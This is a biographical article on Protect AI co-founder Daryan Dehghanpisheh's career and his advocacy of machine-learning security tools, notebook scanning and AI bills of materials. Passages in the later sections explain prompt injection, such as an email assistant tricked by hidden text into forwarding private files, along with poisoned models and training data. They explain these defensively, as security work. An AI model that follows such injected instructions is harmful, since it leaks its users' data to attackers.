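# Daryan Dehghanpisheh: career from Intel and Amazon Web Services to Protect AI and Palo Alto Networks

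## Career at Intel, the New York Stock Exchange, Howard Hughes and Amazon Web Services

Daryan Dehghanpisheh, who goes by D, co-founded Protect AI, a company that secures machine-learning systems, in 2022. Protect AI (2023) identified him as its president in a June announcement of new executives. Before co-founding the company, he worked for the chipmaker Intel, the New York Stock Exchange, the property developer Howard Hughes and the cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services.

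Machine learning means getting a program to find patterns in examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. A machine-learning pipeline is the chain of data, code, tools and stored models that a company uses to build and run such a program. For example, at a bank that wants to catch fraudulent card payments, data scientists gather past payments labeled honest or fraudulent. They often explore these in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines live code, its output and text. They write code that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions match the labels, then save the model as a file. Engineers load that file into the payment software, which uses the model to score each new payment. The team retrains the model as fraudsters change their habits.

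The pipeline "goes beyond code", as Salesforce Ventures' *Welcome, Protect AI!* (2023) puts it, and also includes data, model files and many open-source libraries that outsiders wrote. Security problems can arise in any of these. *Protect AI* (2022), a post by boldstart, an early investor in the company, gives two examples: a saved model file can run an attacker's code, and an attacker can poison the training data by planting examples that teach the model wrong patterns.

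A solution architect is an engineer at a technology vendor who helps customers design systems on its products. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, described the work in a job advertisement for an AI specialist. The architect joins design discussions so that the customer's system will run properly in the cloud, answers urgent technical questions, tells the product teams what is and isn't working, and speaks at conferences. The job also involves selling, and in another advertisement AWS placed its architects beside sales specialists in an organisation responsible for "driving revenue".

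### Two biographies, different titles

Two conference biographies cover Dehghanpisheh's jobs before Protect AI. The Open Source in Finance Forum, a conference on open-source software in financial services, published one in 2024. The other is *Daryan Dehghanpisheh*, a 2026 speaker page from 4YFN, a startup event in Barcelona. The two list the same employers but mostly different job titles.

| Employer | 2024 biography (Open Source in Finance Forum) | 2026 biography (4YFN) |
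|---|---|---|
| Intel | Built the first financial-services team; chief of staff and technical advisor to the global sales and marketing organisation | Chief of staff to the Digital Enterprise Group |
| New York Stock Exchange | Senior vice president and managing director of technology and data products | Senior managing director at "ICE/NYSE" |
| Howard Hughes Corporation | Senior vice president of digital strategy | Senior vice president and managing director of AI |
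| Amazon Web Services | Global leader for AI and machine-learning solution architects | Led the global solution architect team for AI and machine-learning managed services |

Speakers usually supply these texts themselves, so agreement between the two is weak evidence. Some of the differences could come from ordinary shortening, or from picking different posts out of a long stay at one employer. The comparison is useful because it shows where a record from the time would matter most, and a good one exists for Intel.

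### Intel

Dehghanpisheh spent more than 12 years at Intel, according to the 2024 biography. On 18 June 2012 he spoke in New York at a conference of the Securities Technology Analysis Center (STAC), which measures the performance of computing systems for trading firms. The agenda listed him as "Director, Financial Services & Institutions Team, Intel" (STAC, 2012). He directed all of Intel's technical sales and marketing strategy in financial services, and its efforts to secure "design wins", meaning getting customers to build systems around a particular chip. His customers were banks, capital-markets firms and exchanges. According to the agenda, he has a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the University of Arizona, and specialized in discrete mathematics and in designing hardware and software together.

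In his slides from that day, *Low Effort, High Optimization*, Dehghanpisheh (2012) compared two HP servers on "tick-to-trade" latency, the time between receiving a price message and sending the order it triggers. This delay matters to firms that trade on small price movements. One server had Intel's older Xeon 5600 chips, and the other had the new Xeon E5-2600, which Intel was then pitching to financial firms. A-Team Insight's *Intel’s Sandy Bridge Set For Low-Latency Applications* relayed Intel's claim that the new chip could double the speed of financial number crunching.

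The testers replayed recorded market data from CME, the Chicago futures exchange operator, at eight times the market rate. Commercial trading software on the server read the data and sent orders, while an optical tap on the network cable copied the traffic so that a separate machine could time it. The median delay fell from 8.1 microseconds on the old server to 6.2 on the new one, a cut of about 23%.

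The two chips ran at almost the same clock speed, 2.93 and 2.9 gigahertz, so clock speed did not explain the gain. Dehghanpisheh pointed to changes in how the new chip handles input and output. It can pass network data directly to and from the processor's cache, a small store of very fast memory, without going through main memory. The comparison has limits, because the new server had 16 cores against 12 in the old one, and the trading program in the test was "nearly no-op", meaning it made almost no decisions. The test timed the systems around a trading strategy, so a firm whose strategy did heavy calculation on every price could have seen a larger or smaller gain.

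"Low effort" in the title referred to the sales pitch that old software would run faster on a new server. Dehghanpisheh then told the audience how to get more out of the server by switching off the power-saving settings that cause delays, tying each thread of the program to its own core, keeping the working data in cache, and finding out how many cores the strategy needs. He was also open about Intel using such benchmarks to show off new products and get feedback for development. This work is close to what a solution architect does, but with chips instead of cloud services.

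The larger claims about his Intel years are harder to check. His 2024 biography says his roles included "building the first financial services vertical team", meaning a group that serves only that industry. But Rick Carlin, a performance engineer who was also at the 2012 New York conference, had by then spent seven years on Intel's Financial Services Engineering team, so that team dates back to about 2005. WatersTechnology's *Intel Debuts Penryn Family of Processors*, on the 2007 launch of those chips, quoted Rick Jacobsen, Intel's marketing director for the financial-services sector. The claim could still be true, since Dehghanpisheh was probably at Intel by then and may have built the team early, or been the first to put sales, marketing and engineering for the industry under one head. If so, he did this years before the conference at which he appears as director.

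The same biography credits the group with "over $1B of annual revenue contribution". No other source supports the figure, and "contribution" is vague. Banks and exchanges mostly buy Intel's chips inside servers made by other companies, such as the HP machines in the latency test, so a revenue figure for the financial group depends on how Intel credited those sales. The biography does not explain how the figure was calculated.

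Dehghanpisheh's 2024 biography says he was chief of staff for Intel's global sales and marketing, while the 2026 one places him in the same role at the Digital Enterprise Group. That group was a major part of the company, and Intel's *Patrick Gelsinger* lists Gelsinger, later Intel's chief executive, as one of its general managers. The group also had dealings with finance. In WatersTechnology's *Intel Launches Nehalem Line*, its director of operations, Steve Smith, named high-volume traders among the intended users of a coming workstation. Dehghanpisheh could have held both posts over 12 years, and the 2024 biography mentions "a variety of other leadership roles". Neither biography names the executive he served.

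### The New York Stock Exchange

After running financial-services sales at Intel, Dehghanpisheh joined the New York Stock Exchange, which had been one of Intel's customers. Stanley Young, then chief executive of the exchange's technology arm, NYSE Technologies, went to San Francisco for the launch of Intel's Xeon 7500 chip and promoted its potential for fast trading, according to A-Team Insight's *Intel’s Nehalem EX Changes the Game for Low Latency*. Intel also learned from the exchange, working through details such as processor tuning on a cloud service that the exchange ran for trading firms from a New Jersey data centre, according to Rundle's *Intel Learns Lessons from NYSE Tech's Cloud Platform*.

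Neither biography dates his move to the exchange. He was still at Intel in June 2012, and according to the 2024 biography he was building a system at Howard Hughes in 2015, so the exchange job falls between those dates. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), a rival exchange operator, bought the exchange's parent company, NYSE Euronext, in 2013. The 2026 biography's "ICE/NYSE" suggests that he stayed on after the takeover, although it may just be the current name of the business.

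A managing director of technology and data products at an exchange oversees the products it sells besides trading. NYSE Technologies had three divisions, for liquidity, infrastructure and content. A-Team Insight listed its main products as a data feed that combined prices from many markets, networks that linked trading firms, and software that matched buyers with sellers. In September 2013, just before the takeover, NYSE Technologies (2013) announced Tick as a Service, which would offer historical market data on demand so that a firm could test a trading idea against past prices without storing years of data itself. The biographies don't name NYSE Technologies as Dehghanpisheh's division, but his 2024 title fits its business closely.

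If he did work there, he joined a unit that the trade press expected ICE to break up and sell in pieces. A-Team Insight reported that Markit, a financial-data company, had withdrawn from a deal, and that senior executives of the parent company, including the chief financial officer, would leave shortly after the acquisition.

### Howard Hughes Corporation

Dehghanpisheh went from the exchange to Howard Hughes, which owns, manages and develops homes, offices and shops across the United States. Borchersen-Keto (2023) described a portfolio that ran from the Seaport district of Lower Manhattan to Hawaii and included several master-planned communities, which are towns laid out by one developer, such as The Woodlands near Houston.

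There, according to the 2024 biography, he "built an industry leading AI platform" in 2015 to price illiquid assets and model their economics. An illiquid asset is one its owner can't sell quickly at a known price. An office tower, for example, may sell once in 20 years, so it often has no recent sale price. The biography doesn't specify the assets or the technique, but at this company the assets were presumably land and buildings, which have well-known standard pricing methods.

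The basic method is to learn from similar properties that did sell. In its simplest form the model is an equation:

log *P* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *e*

Here *P* is the sale price, each *x* is a feature of the property (floor area, age, distance from the city centre, date of sale), and *e* is the part of the price that the features don't explain. A computer uses past sales to find the weights, the *b*s, that make the errors as small as possible overall. An analyst can then enter the features of an unsold building to get an estimate. Machine-learning versions often replace the sum with a large set of decision trees, which can capture how the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a water view may add a great deal to the price of a flat but nothing to that of a warehouse.

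Modelling an asset's economics usually means forecasting its income and converting that into a value today. Income of *C* expected in year *t* is worth *C* / (1 + *r*)^*t* now, where *r* is the yearly return an investor demands, and the asset's value is the sum over all years. A building that brings in $1 million a year for ten years, at a required return of 8%, is worth about $6.7 million before counting any resale. Machine learning can help estimate inputs such as future rents and vacancies.

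Both methods have few sales to learn from, because illiquid assets rarely sell and a planned town outside Houston has hardly any close equivalents. A fair test of such a platform would compare its estimates with the prices buyers later paid. The biography includes no such comparison, so "industry leading" remains his own description.

The change of title matters more here than elsewhere because it changes the job from digital strategy, with the AI platform as one thing he built, to AI itself. He might have held the two titles one after the other, but the 2024 wording is safer, since the 2026 version dates from a time when he was selling AI security and gives no detail to support the grander title.

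### Amazon Web Services

Dehghanpisheh worked at AWS at some point between the Howard Hughes platform of 2015 and the founding of Protect AI in 2022; neither biography gives more exact dates. This is the only job that the biographies describe in nearly the same way. On 15 December 2022, boldstart gave his former position as "AWS, global leader AI/ML Solution Architects", almost word for word the title in the 2024 biography. The firm had just invested in Protect AI and very likely took the title from the founders, so its post is only modest confirmation. It does show that the title was in use within months of the company's launch and was not inflated later. In the same post, boldstart introduces him as a former colleague of Ian Swanson, who led go-to-market (the work of selling a product) for AWS's AI business and later founded Protect AI with him and Badar Ahmed.

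The 2024 biography describes his team as "customer facing engineering resources". Its architects worked with customers such as banks and retailers to decide how their data would reach a model, where the model would run and which AWS services would do each part. According to the 2026 biography, the team also covered managed services, for which AWS runs the underlying machines and software and the customer pays for use. They would have seen many customers' pipelines from the inside, including their weak points.

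The title "global leader" does not necessarily mean that Dehghanpisheh was the only one. Denis Batalov has been responsible for AWS's specialist machine-learning architects worldwide, according to Hg's *Denis Batalov, Worldwide Technical Leader, ML and AI*. Arun Subramaniyan led a global solutions team at AWS for machine learning, quantum computing and several other fields before moving to Intel, according to MIT Technology Review's *Arun Subramaniyan*. The three may have led the work one after another, or AWS may have divided it by product or function. The narrower phrase in the 2026 biography, "AI/ML managed services", could well describe Dehghanpisheh's share.

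The boldest claim in the 2024 biography is that his team helped AWS's AI business "become the largest AI/ML business in the world". It doesn't say whether "largest" refers to revenue, customers or something else. Amazon didn't report machine learning sales separately from the rest of AWS in those years, so outsiders couldn't directly rank its AI business against Microsoft's or Google's. Protect AI's website made a more careful claim, that its founders had experience of "running some of the largest AI businesses in the world", which is easy to believe given AWS's size.

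## The founding of Protect AI, 2021 to 2022

Ian Swanson had the idea for Protect AI and a promise of money before Dehghanpisheh joined, according to boldstart's *From Inception to AI security leader* (2025), a thread the investor posted on 28 April to celebrate the company's sale. About three and a half years earlier, so around October 2021, Swanson was in Hawaii with Ed Sim, boldstart's founding partner. He texted Sim to suggest stepping outside, and they talked about securing AI. An hour later Sim brought in a partner, Ellen Chisa. Swanson had no slides or company name, but boldstart committed at once and asked only that he find the right co-founders. He chose Badar Ahmed and Dehghanpisheh.

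This investor's account was given after the company had succeeded, and it is vague about dates. The firmest date is 25 March 2022, when boldstart wrote its first cheque. GeekWire, in a 2025 interview with Swanson, reported that he launched the company with both co-founders in 2021, while Salesforce Ventures, a later investor, gives 2022. They could both be right if GeekWire counted from the idea and Salesforce Ventures from the first investment. Swanson's two years at AWS, which followed his departure from Oracle in 2019, also ended in about 2021.

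The safer date for Dehghanpisheh's arrival at Protect AI is 2022. He could have joined late in 2021, but only GeekWire's one-sentence summary places him at the company that year, and boldstart's account has him joining after the Hawaii talk.

### The three founders

Protect AI was Swanson's third startup. According to GeekWire's report on the launch, the first two were Sometrics, a virtual-currency and game-payments business that American Express bought in 2011, and DataScience.com, a cloud workspace that Oracle bought in 2018. Ahmed had been head of engineering at DataScience.com and then an engineering leader at Oracle, so he had already built a product with Swanson. By 2025 he was Protect AI's chief technology officer.

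Dehghanpisheh and Swanson had been colleagues at AWS, so Dehghanpisheh must have worked there for at least part of 2019 to 2021, a detail missing from both of his biographies. According to boldstart, Swanson noticed at AWS that security problems multiplied as customers added code and data sources. Customers dealt with security late, if at all.

It is less clear how many customers he had watched. At the launch, Swanson spoke of more than 100,000, but in the 2026 Palo Alto Networks podcast episode *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, he said AWS had over 80,000 AI customers.

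Swanson told GeekWire in 2025 that many rivals "came from security" and did not really understand AI. The published backgrounds of Protect AI's three founders are in AI, sales and engineering rather than security. The company got its security experience from investors and advisers, and later by hiring.

It's unclear exactly when Dehghanpisheh became president, and he may well have held the title from the start. Its earliest known use is in Protect AI's announcement of 8 June 2023. In December 2022, GeekWire and boldstart both mentioned his former job at AWS but gave him no title at Protect AI.

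In the June announcement, Dehghanpisheh spoke for the company about hiring a chief information security officer, a head of marketing and a head of threat research, and he linked the hires to customer demand and the need to "educate the market". This suggests that his job was mainly commercial and that Ahmed handled engineering. Boldstart also wanted the founders to make at least the first ten sales themselves, and Dehghanpisheh had run sales and marketing teams since his time at Intel.

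### The first customers

According to GeekWire's 2025 interview, Protect AI began with adversarial machine learning, which deals with attempts to fool or manipulate a model. An attacker might, for example, change a few pixels in a photo so that the model mistakes one object for another. The idea found few buyers. The founders realised only later that many customers were running models on a huge scale with large gaps in their security.

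In a post on Protect AI's blog, Dehghanpisheh recalled early talks with some of the company's most advanced partners. All of them described trouble overseeing their pipelines, and some raised regulation, but only two mentioned deliberate manipulation of a model. The founders investigated and concluded that even the most advanced companies kept no detailed inventory of what went into their machine-learning code. Without one, a company would struggle to respond to a flaw like the one in Log4j, a logging tool built into a vast number of programs, because it wouldn't know which of its systems contained the faulty component.

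The blog's index, *Posts by Daryan Dehghanpisheh*, dates the post to 21 October 2022, but the text mentions the recent release of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November. Either someone revised the post or the date is wrong. The post is also a sales argument written to introduce the company's products, but the detail about the two partners is believable because it undercuts the company's first idea.

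### DevSecOps and MLSecOps

Protect AI called its field MLSecOps, a name modelled on DevSecOps. Software companies traditionally had one team to write programs and another to run them. Under DevOps, the two teams work closely together and automate much of the testing and release to make changes quickly. DevSecOps adds security checks to every stage of this work. For instance, a scanner can search each change a programmer submits for passwords and for libraries with known flaws, and block the change if it finds any. Engineers call this "shifting left" because the check moves closer to the start of a timeline that runs from left to right.

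DevSecOps became popular in the early 2010s, according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), though practitioners still don't agree on a single model of it. Academic interest came later, and a 2016 review mentioned in *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021) covered just five peer-reviewed articles and three conference presentations.

MLSecOps is the same practice applied to the machine-learning pipeline. In *The Five Pillars Of MLSecOps With Ian Swanson*, a podcast episode from Snyk, which makes security tools for programmers, Swanson explained why he thought machine learning needed its own version. Ordinary software will probably keep working as long as its requirements stay the same. But because a model learns from data, it can start giving wrong answers when the world changes, even if its code hasn't.

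His other reason is timing. A data scientist may open a notebook on a live system with sensitive data, install third-party packages and run experiments before submitting any code. A scanner that only looks at submitted code will miss this stage. This is a good argument for checking notebooks early, though it applies to anyone who experiments on live systems, not just people training models.

Swanson said in the 2026 podcast that Protect AI "helped coin" the term MLSecOps three and a half to four years earlier, in about 2022. Robust Intelligence (2023), another AI security company, credited Eugene Neelou with coining it in 2017. That date is also uncertain, because the writer was a colleague of Neelou's and gave him the credit six years later, but it is enough to make Protect AI's claim doubtful.

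Others now use the term without referring to the company. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (Evans and Shorov, 2025), a post on the Open Source Security Foundation's blog, introduced a guide to the practice. Some researchers prefer to put "Sec" first, as in *SecMLOps* (2026), which also calls for security throughout the life of a machine-learning system.

### The launch and NB Defense

Protect AI worked without publicity until 15 December 2022, when it announced $13.5 million in seed funding. Acrew Capital and boldstart led the round, and Mark Kraynak of Acrew and Sim of boldstart joined the board. The other backers included three security veterans, Shlomo Kramer, Nir Polak and Dimitri Sirota. Boldstart called this the company's "initial" round, so its March investment was probably part of the total. When it announced the round, Protect AI had 15 employees and expected to hire two more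 by the end of the year.

Its first product was NB Defense, a free scanner for Jupyter notebooks. In SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity startup Protect AI launches with $13.5 million in funding* (2022), Swanson said the company started with notebooks because nearly all machine-learning code begins in one. Chris King, the head of product, had been a solution architect for AI services at AWS. In *Announcing NB Defense* (2022), he admitted that in a rush he might put an authentication token, which works much like a password, directly into a notebook. None of the tools he used to secure ordinary code worked on the code in his notebooks.

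Ordinary scanners failed on notebooks because they were built for files that contain only code, and notebooks contain other material too. NB Defense reads the cells, the blocks that make up a notebook, and passes their contents to existing security tools. It then shows the results next to the relevant cell or in a separate report.

The scanner looks for four things:

- passwords, tokens and other credentials
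- personal information
- software packages with publicly known vulnerabilities
- packages whose licences may restrict commercial use

The command-line version can run all four checks on a whole project. An extension for JupyterLab, a program for editing notebooks, checks only the open notebook, and only for credentials and personal information.

Suppose a data scientist types `password = "sunshine42"` into a notebook cell to connect to a customer database. NB Defense searches the cell using detect-secrets, an open-source library from Yelp. The library looks for patterns that match many kinds of credentials, such as AWS keys and GitHub tokens, and for words that suggest a secret. It flags this line because it contains the word "password". The data scientist finds the file name and cell number in the report, deletes the line and scans again. If anyone else has already seen the notebook, the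 password also needs to be changed.

Some secrets have no telltale word next to them, so the library also looks for strings that seem random. According to Protect AI's *Secrets Detection*, it measures this with Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is each distinct character's share of the string. A string of one repeated letter scores 0, while 32 different characters score 5. The default threshold is 4.5 for text in Base64, an encoding that many keys use. A string needs at least 23 characters to score that high. If the data scientist had written `x = "sunshine42"` instead, the scanner would probably have missed the password because it is too short to reach the threshold.

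NB Defense doesn't run any code, and a secret may appear only in a notebook's output, such as a token in an error message. Protect AI therefore tells users to run the notebook before scanning it. To find personal information, the tool uses a small language model on the user's computer, so the data never leaves it. As an example of a package problem, King gave an old version of pytorch-lightning, a machine-learning library, with a known flaw that an update would fix. A team can also have the scan run automatically before anyone adds a change to the shared code.

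At first, users had to request a licence key. Protect AI later released the tool as open source, and anyone can now install it with one command from the project's page, *NB Defense*.

NB Defense mostly checked for familiar security problems in an unfamiliar kind of file, the notebook. In its launch publicity, the company also warned of poisoned training data and saved models that run an attacker's code, but the tool checked for neither. According to Help Net Security's *Protect AI emerges from stealth and raises $13.5 million*, the company scanned more than 1,000 public notebooks before the launch and found "many examples" of exposed credentials, along with leaked personal information and serious vulnerabilities. It published no counts with this claim, so the scan shows that such leaks happen but not how common they are.

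### Persuading security chiefs

Swanson told GeekWire at the launch that it would be a challenge to convince security executives that their existing tools did not work beyond traditional code. Dan Plastina, a former head of AWS's security services who advised Protect AI, said that scanning machine-learning code was "not yet a priority" for most security chiefs, which he blamed on a lack of suitable tools. Another possible reason is that few companies had yet suffered an attack damaging enough to make them look for them.

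In his blog post, Dehghanpisheh argued that security vendors lacked expertise in machine learning, while many companies selling machine-learning platforms assumed that security vendors would handle the problem. His former employer, Amazon Web Services, was one of the largest of these companies, so he was in a good position to know, but he also had a product to sell.

Giving NB Defense away avoided the difficulty, at least for a while, because a data scientist could install it without asking a security chief for money. But because the tool was free, downloads could not show whether companies would pay for such protection.

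A year later, Swanson (2023) told a House subcommittee in *Considering DHS' and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* that the company had at first needed to convince industries that AI required security. By then, he said, businesses and governments were discussing the need openly. In his 2025 interview with GeekWire, he attributed the change to ChatGPT, which had come out about two weeks before Protect AI's launch.

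## Writing, podcast and talks as president, 2023 to 2025

Dehghanpisheh argued publicly for MLSecOps in blog posts, podcast episodes and talks at trade conferences. An author page on Protect AI's website lists seven posts under his name. Most use "we" for the company and end by advertising its products, so colleagues may have helped write them.

### AI zero days and the MLflow flaw

A zero day is a security flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has had time to fix it. In his Protect AI blog post *AI Zero Days: Why we need MLSecOps, now*, Dehghanpisheh applied the term to flaws in the packages, tools and models that make up a machine-learning pipeline. He also recalled the company's early talks with partners.

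His main example was a data scientist who imports a package an attacker has tampered with. The package could plant malicious code in every model trained on that machine, and that code could later leak the data the models process. Importing a package runs its code in any Python program, so the danger isn't specific to Jupyter notebooks. His stronger points were that notebooks often run on powerful machines and that data scientists share them with less thought for security than application developers have.

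On 7 March 2023, Dehghanpisheh reported in Protect AI's *AIØD* that the company had found two critical flaws in versions of MLflow before 2.2.2. MLflow is an open-source tool, created by the software company Databricks, that records machine-learning experiments and stores the resulting models. An attacker could use the flaws to steal models and take over the server, or even the owner's cloud account. According to Constantin's *Critical flaw in AI testing framework MLflow*, the tool didn't require a login by default. In June, Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023) described two ways around the first fixes, both closed in version 2.2.3.

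Dehghanpisheh wrote that users downloaded MLflow over 13 million times a month, and that a scan had found more than 800 organisations whose MLflow was reachable from the internet. He assumed that each organisation was vulnerable until it installed the fix, and he reported no break-ins.

He also presented the flaws as proof of a gap between existing security tools and the needs of machine learning. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the flaws were of a kind long familiar from web software. The new difficulty was finding the affected servers, since common network scanners such as Nmap did not recognise MLflow. Protect AI submitted the missing details to Nmap's database, which suggests that a small addition to an old tool could be enough to detect those servers. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*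 (2026) disclosed another serious flaw in MLflow in February, which attackers could exploit without logging in.

### Language models and Google's framework

In May and June 2023, Dehghanpisheh published four short commentaries on other people's work. The most useful one is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. For example, an assistant that handles someone's email might forward private files because a message it opened contained instructions to do so.

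The programmer Simon Willison had suggested dividing such an assistant into two models. A "privileged" model takes instructions from the user and can act, for example by sending email, while a "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but has no tools, so an attacker who controls it can do little directly. In Protect AI's *A Tale of Two LLMs* (2023), Dehghanpisheh liked the idea but told builders to watch the connection between the models, because hidden instructions can reach the privileged model if it receives the quarantined model's output unchecked.

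He recommended keeping an inventory of the system's parts, which he called an "ML Bill of Materials", because a design with two models has more to keep track of. A team could use the inventory to see what it is running, but the inventory wouldn't stop a prompt injection. He also described the attack imprecisely, writing that it could trick models into "misclassifying data". That phrase fits adversarial attacks that use altered photos better than it fits an email assistant following a stranger's instructions.

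Another commentary seems to misread its source, Sven Cattell's AI Village article *The Spherical Cow of ML Security*. A "spherical cow" is a physicists' joke about absurdly simple models. Dehghanpisheh (2023), in *Blog Byte*, took the phrase as a warning against careless assumptions, such as believing that nobody can attack a model. But Cattell was defending simplicity. He set out to describe the simplest way of managing a model's risk, and argued that in this field "this cow exists" and that regulators had overlooked it. Dehghanpisheh's warning is sensible, but it doesn't address that argument.

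In Protect AI's *What’s Old is New*, he discussed security writer Daniel Miessler's map of possible attacks on AI systems. He singled out AI assistants as a target because they must know a lot about their users to be helpful. He also complained that existing tools could not show who had changed a model or its pipeline, or when and where.

The last of the four was about Google's Secure AI Framework, a set of security principles published in June 2023. Dehghanpisheh welcomed it in a post on Protect AI's blog, but wrote that "frameworks alone won’t solve the problem". He argued that machine-learning and security teams often misunderstood each other and that both lacked tools to see where their systems were exposed. By contrast, Phil Venables of Google said that mature organisations already used many of the practices in other areas and that securing AI was much like managing access to data, according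 to Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023).

### Does machine learning need its own security tools?

Dehghanpisheh discussed this question in a 2024 episode of the MLSecOps Podcast, which Protect AI produced. His co-host was Martin Stanley of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The guests were Gary Givental of IBM and Kaleb Walton, who had recently left IBM for the credit-scoring company FICO.

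In Protect AI's transcript *Securing AI*, Stanley said that CISA "considers AI to be software" and therefore expects vendors to deal with basic security problems before they sell it, as with any other program. He thought existing security and privacy specialists could contribute a great deal. Walton agreed that the basics come first. He called DevSecOps and ordinary infrastructure security "the basic blocking and tackling" and advised companies to get those right before adding anything for AI.

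Dehghanpisheh said that responsibility in DevSecOps is spread across a company, but that in the past year companies had begun to appoint directors of AI security with staff and a budget. He did not say how many companies had done so or name any. He then listed the tools he thought these directors needed, for model scanning, visibility, auditing and tracing.

The four disagreed less than this suggests. Dehghanpisheh said the new tools would "complement your existing processes", and the two guests described problems that ordinary practice had not solved. Walton said a programmer can write software using made-up data, while a researcher needs real data to build a model. His researchers at IBM also lacked the automatic checks that developers were used to. Givental's team trained models on data from its customers' systems, and he said the safety of that data was "another dimension" they had not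 had to think about much before. He agreed that scanning a model required different tools, and Walton said he had applied less MLSecOps than he wanted at IBM because the tools were immature.

Walton and Dehghanpisheh disagreed mostly about emphasis. Walton tried to fit machine learning into a process he already knew, while Dehghanpisheh tended to treat each difference as a reason for a new kind of product, the kind his company sold. When he asked for one practice to start with, neither guest named a tool. Givental wanted secure places where data scientists could work with sensitive data. Walton wanted data scientists and security staff to experience each other's problems, which Dehghanpisheh summed up as "spread the pain".

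Model scanning, or checking a stored model file for malicious or unsafe code before loading it, is the best argument for a separate tool. A saved model consists mostly of numbers, but some file formats can also hold code, which runs when someone loads the model, as Chris King of Protect AI said in The MLSecOps Podcast's *Season 2 Finale*. A scanner built for source code isn't designed to check for this code. A model scanner reads the file without running it and flags instructions that a model has no reason to contain, such as a command to start another program. It can't tell whether someone has poisoned the training data, because poisoning changes the model's numbers without adding malicious code.

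Others in the industry also take both sides. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has written that threats to machine learning need "fundamentally different defensive approaches", while also planning guidance that adapts DevSecOps. Protect AI's *Securing U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a submission to the White House that names two other employees as contacts, described AI systems as vulnerable "like any other software", which is close to Stanley's view.

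Stanley also separated risks to systems and data, which were CISA's concern, from harm that AI systems do to people. Nearly everything Dehghanpisheh wrote is about the first group: tampered packages and models, poisoned data, flawed tools and prompt injection. He touched on misuse when he asked Alexander Titus, a biosecurity researcher, how to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology without losing the benefits. He said the imbalance felt "almost impossible to manage", and Titus replied that there was no good answer. In Protect AI's *Defining Moments from the Insight Jam*, Dehghanpisheh noted that several US states already had AI laws and predicted that the courts would have the final say. He has no known public position on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Swanson's testimony to Congress does not necessarily reflect Dehghanpisheh's views.

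### The AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software and their versions. Moyle (2024), in *Are AI BOMs the Future?*, compares it to the ingredients label that someone with an allergy checks before eating. If another flaw like the one in Log4j appears, a company with these lists doesn't have to ask each supplier whether its software is affected, and suppliers may otherwise have to ask their own suppliers.

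An AI bill of materials also covers models and datasets. Dehghanpisheh recommended one in his May 2023 post on language models, and on 6 May 2024 he gave a short talk on the subject during the RSA Conference, a large security event in San Francisco. Protect AI's agenda lists the talk at the company's own exhibition booth. Diana Kelley, the company's chief information security officer, gave its official conference session.

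Dehghanpisheh was promoting an idea that others already shared, although Protect AI's account of the talk, *Revolutionizing AI Security with an AI Bill of Materials (AI-BOM)*, credits him with introducing it. CycloneDX, a widely used format for software bills of materials, had supported machine-learning models since June 2023, and a US Army official had discussed an AI bill of materials that May. The same conference also had a separate track and meetup on the subject, as Radcliff (2024) reported in *SBOMs Top of Mind at RSAC 2024*.

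According to the company's account, the list should include:

- the models and data that a system depends on
- risks from their licences
- details of the pipeline
- the training data and where it came from
- "known and unknown vulnerabilities"

The last item is unrealistic, since undiscovered flaws can't be listed. Dehghanpisheh was more careful in his own Protect AI post, *Securing the AI Future*, which described an inventory of datasets, algorithms, models and information about them. He then went through the seven stages of a cyberattack, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's goal, and claimed that the inventory would help at each. This is convincing where the defender needs to know what is in the system, for instance to see where malicious code could get in. It is less convincing for blocking an attacker's commands, which also requires other tools.

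If a software bill of materials lists only code packages, two AI systems that run the same code with different models look identical, even when one of the models is poisoned. This is partly because of how companies fill in the list. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out in *Driving AI Transparency* that CISA wrote in 2023 that these lists should include AI models and their data.

### Tracing one compromised model

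Dehghanpisheh worried about attacks on widely shared models because a single attack can affect everyone who builds on them. Suppose a bank's teams download an open language model, Base 1.2, from a public website and adapt it for different jobs. The bank keeps an AI bill of materials that records each parent model's hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file gives a different code.

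| The bank's model | Parent model | Hash of parent file | Where the bank uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint sorter | Base 1.2 | 9f3a | Complaints desk |
| Chatbot | Base 1.2 | 41c7 | Website |
| Complaint summariser | Complaint sorter | d208 | Reports to managers |
| Fraud scorer | None (built from scratch) | None | Card payments |

Researchers then announce that an attacker replaced Base 1.2 on the website with a poisoned copy, and they publish its hash, 9f3a. The bank's security team works through the list:

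1. It searches for 9f3a and finds the complaint sorter, which it takes offline.
2. It looks for models made from the complaint sorter and finds the summariser. A search for 9f3a alone would have missed this one, because adapting a model changes the file and so the hash.
3. It checks the chatbot, whose parent has the same name and version. But the chatbot's team downloaded the file before the swap, and 41c7 matches the clean original, so the chatbot can stay online.
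4. It rules out the fraud scorer, which has no parent, and rebuilds the two affected models from a clean copy.

This works only if someone discovers the poisoned copy and every team has recorded its model's parent. Friedman and Leiserson warn that names are unreliable because developers reuse and shorten them. They also warn that a model's ancestry can be hard to document after heavy retraining or merging with other models.

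### Objections and adoption by 2026

The security firm Trail of Bits had raised deeper problems in February 2024, three months before Dehghanpisheh's talk, when the US Army asked for advice on making such lists. In *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, the firm called the idea a natural extension of existing lists but doubted that it could support a full security audit. For example, an attacker who controls the order in which a model sees its training data may be able to poison the model, and a list of that data would look the same whether or not the order had been manipulated.

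The firm also objected that the Army's plan left out hardware, such as graphics chips that may leak data. A company that builds on a hosted model like ChatGPT doesn't control the model's training and may be unable to find out what went into it. Even a complete list would have to be checked against a database of weaknesses in AI models, and no good one existed. Trail of Bits judged that practical tools for automatically tracing where data came from were "still years away".

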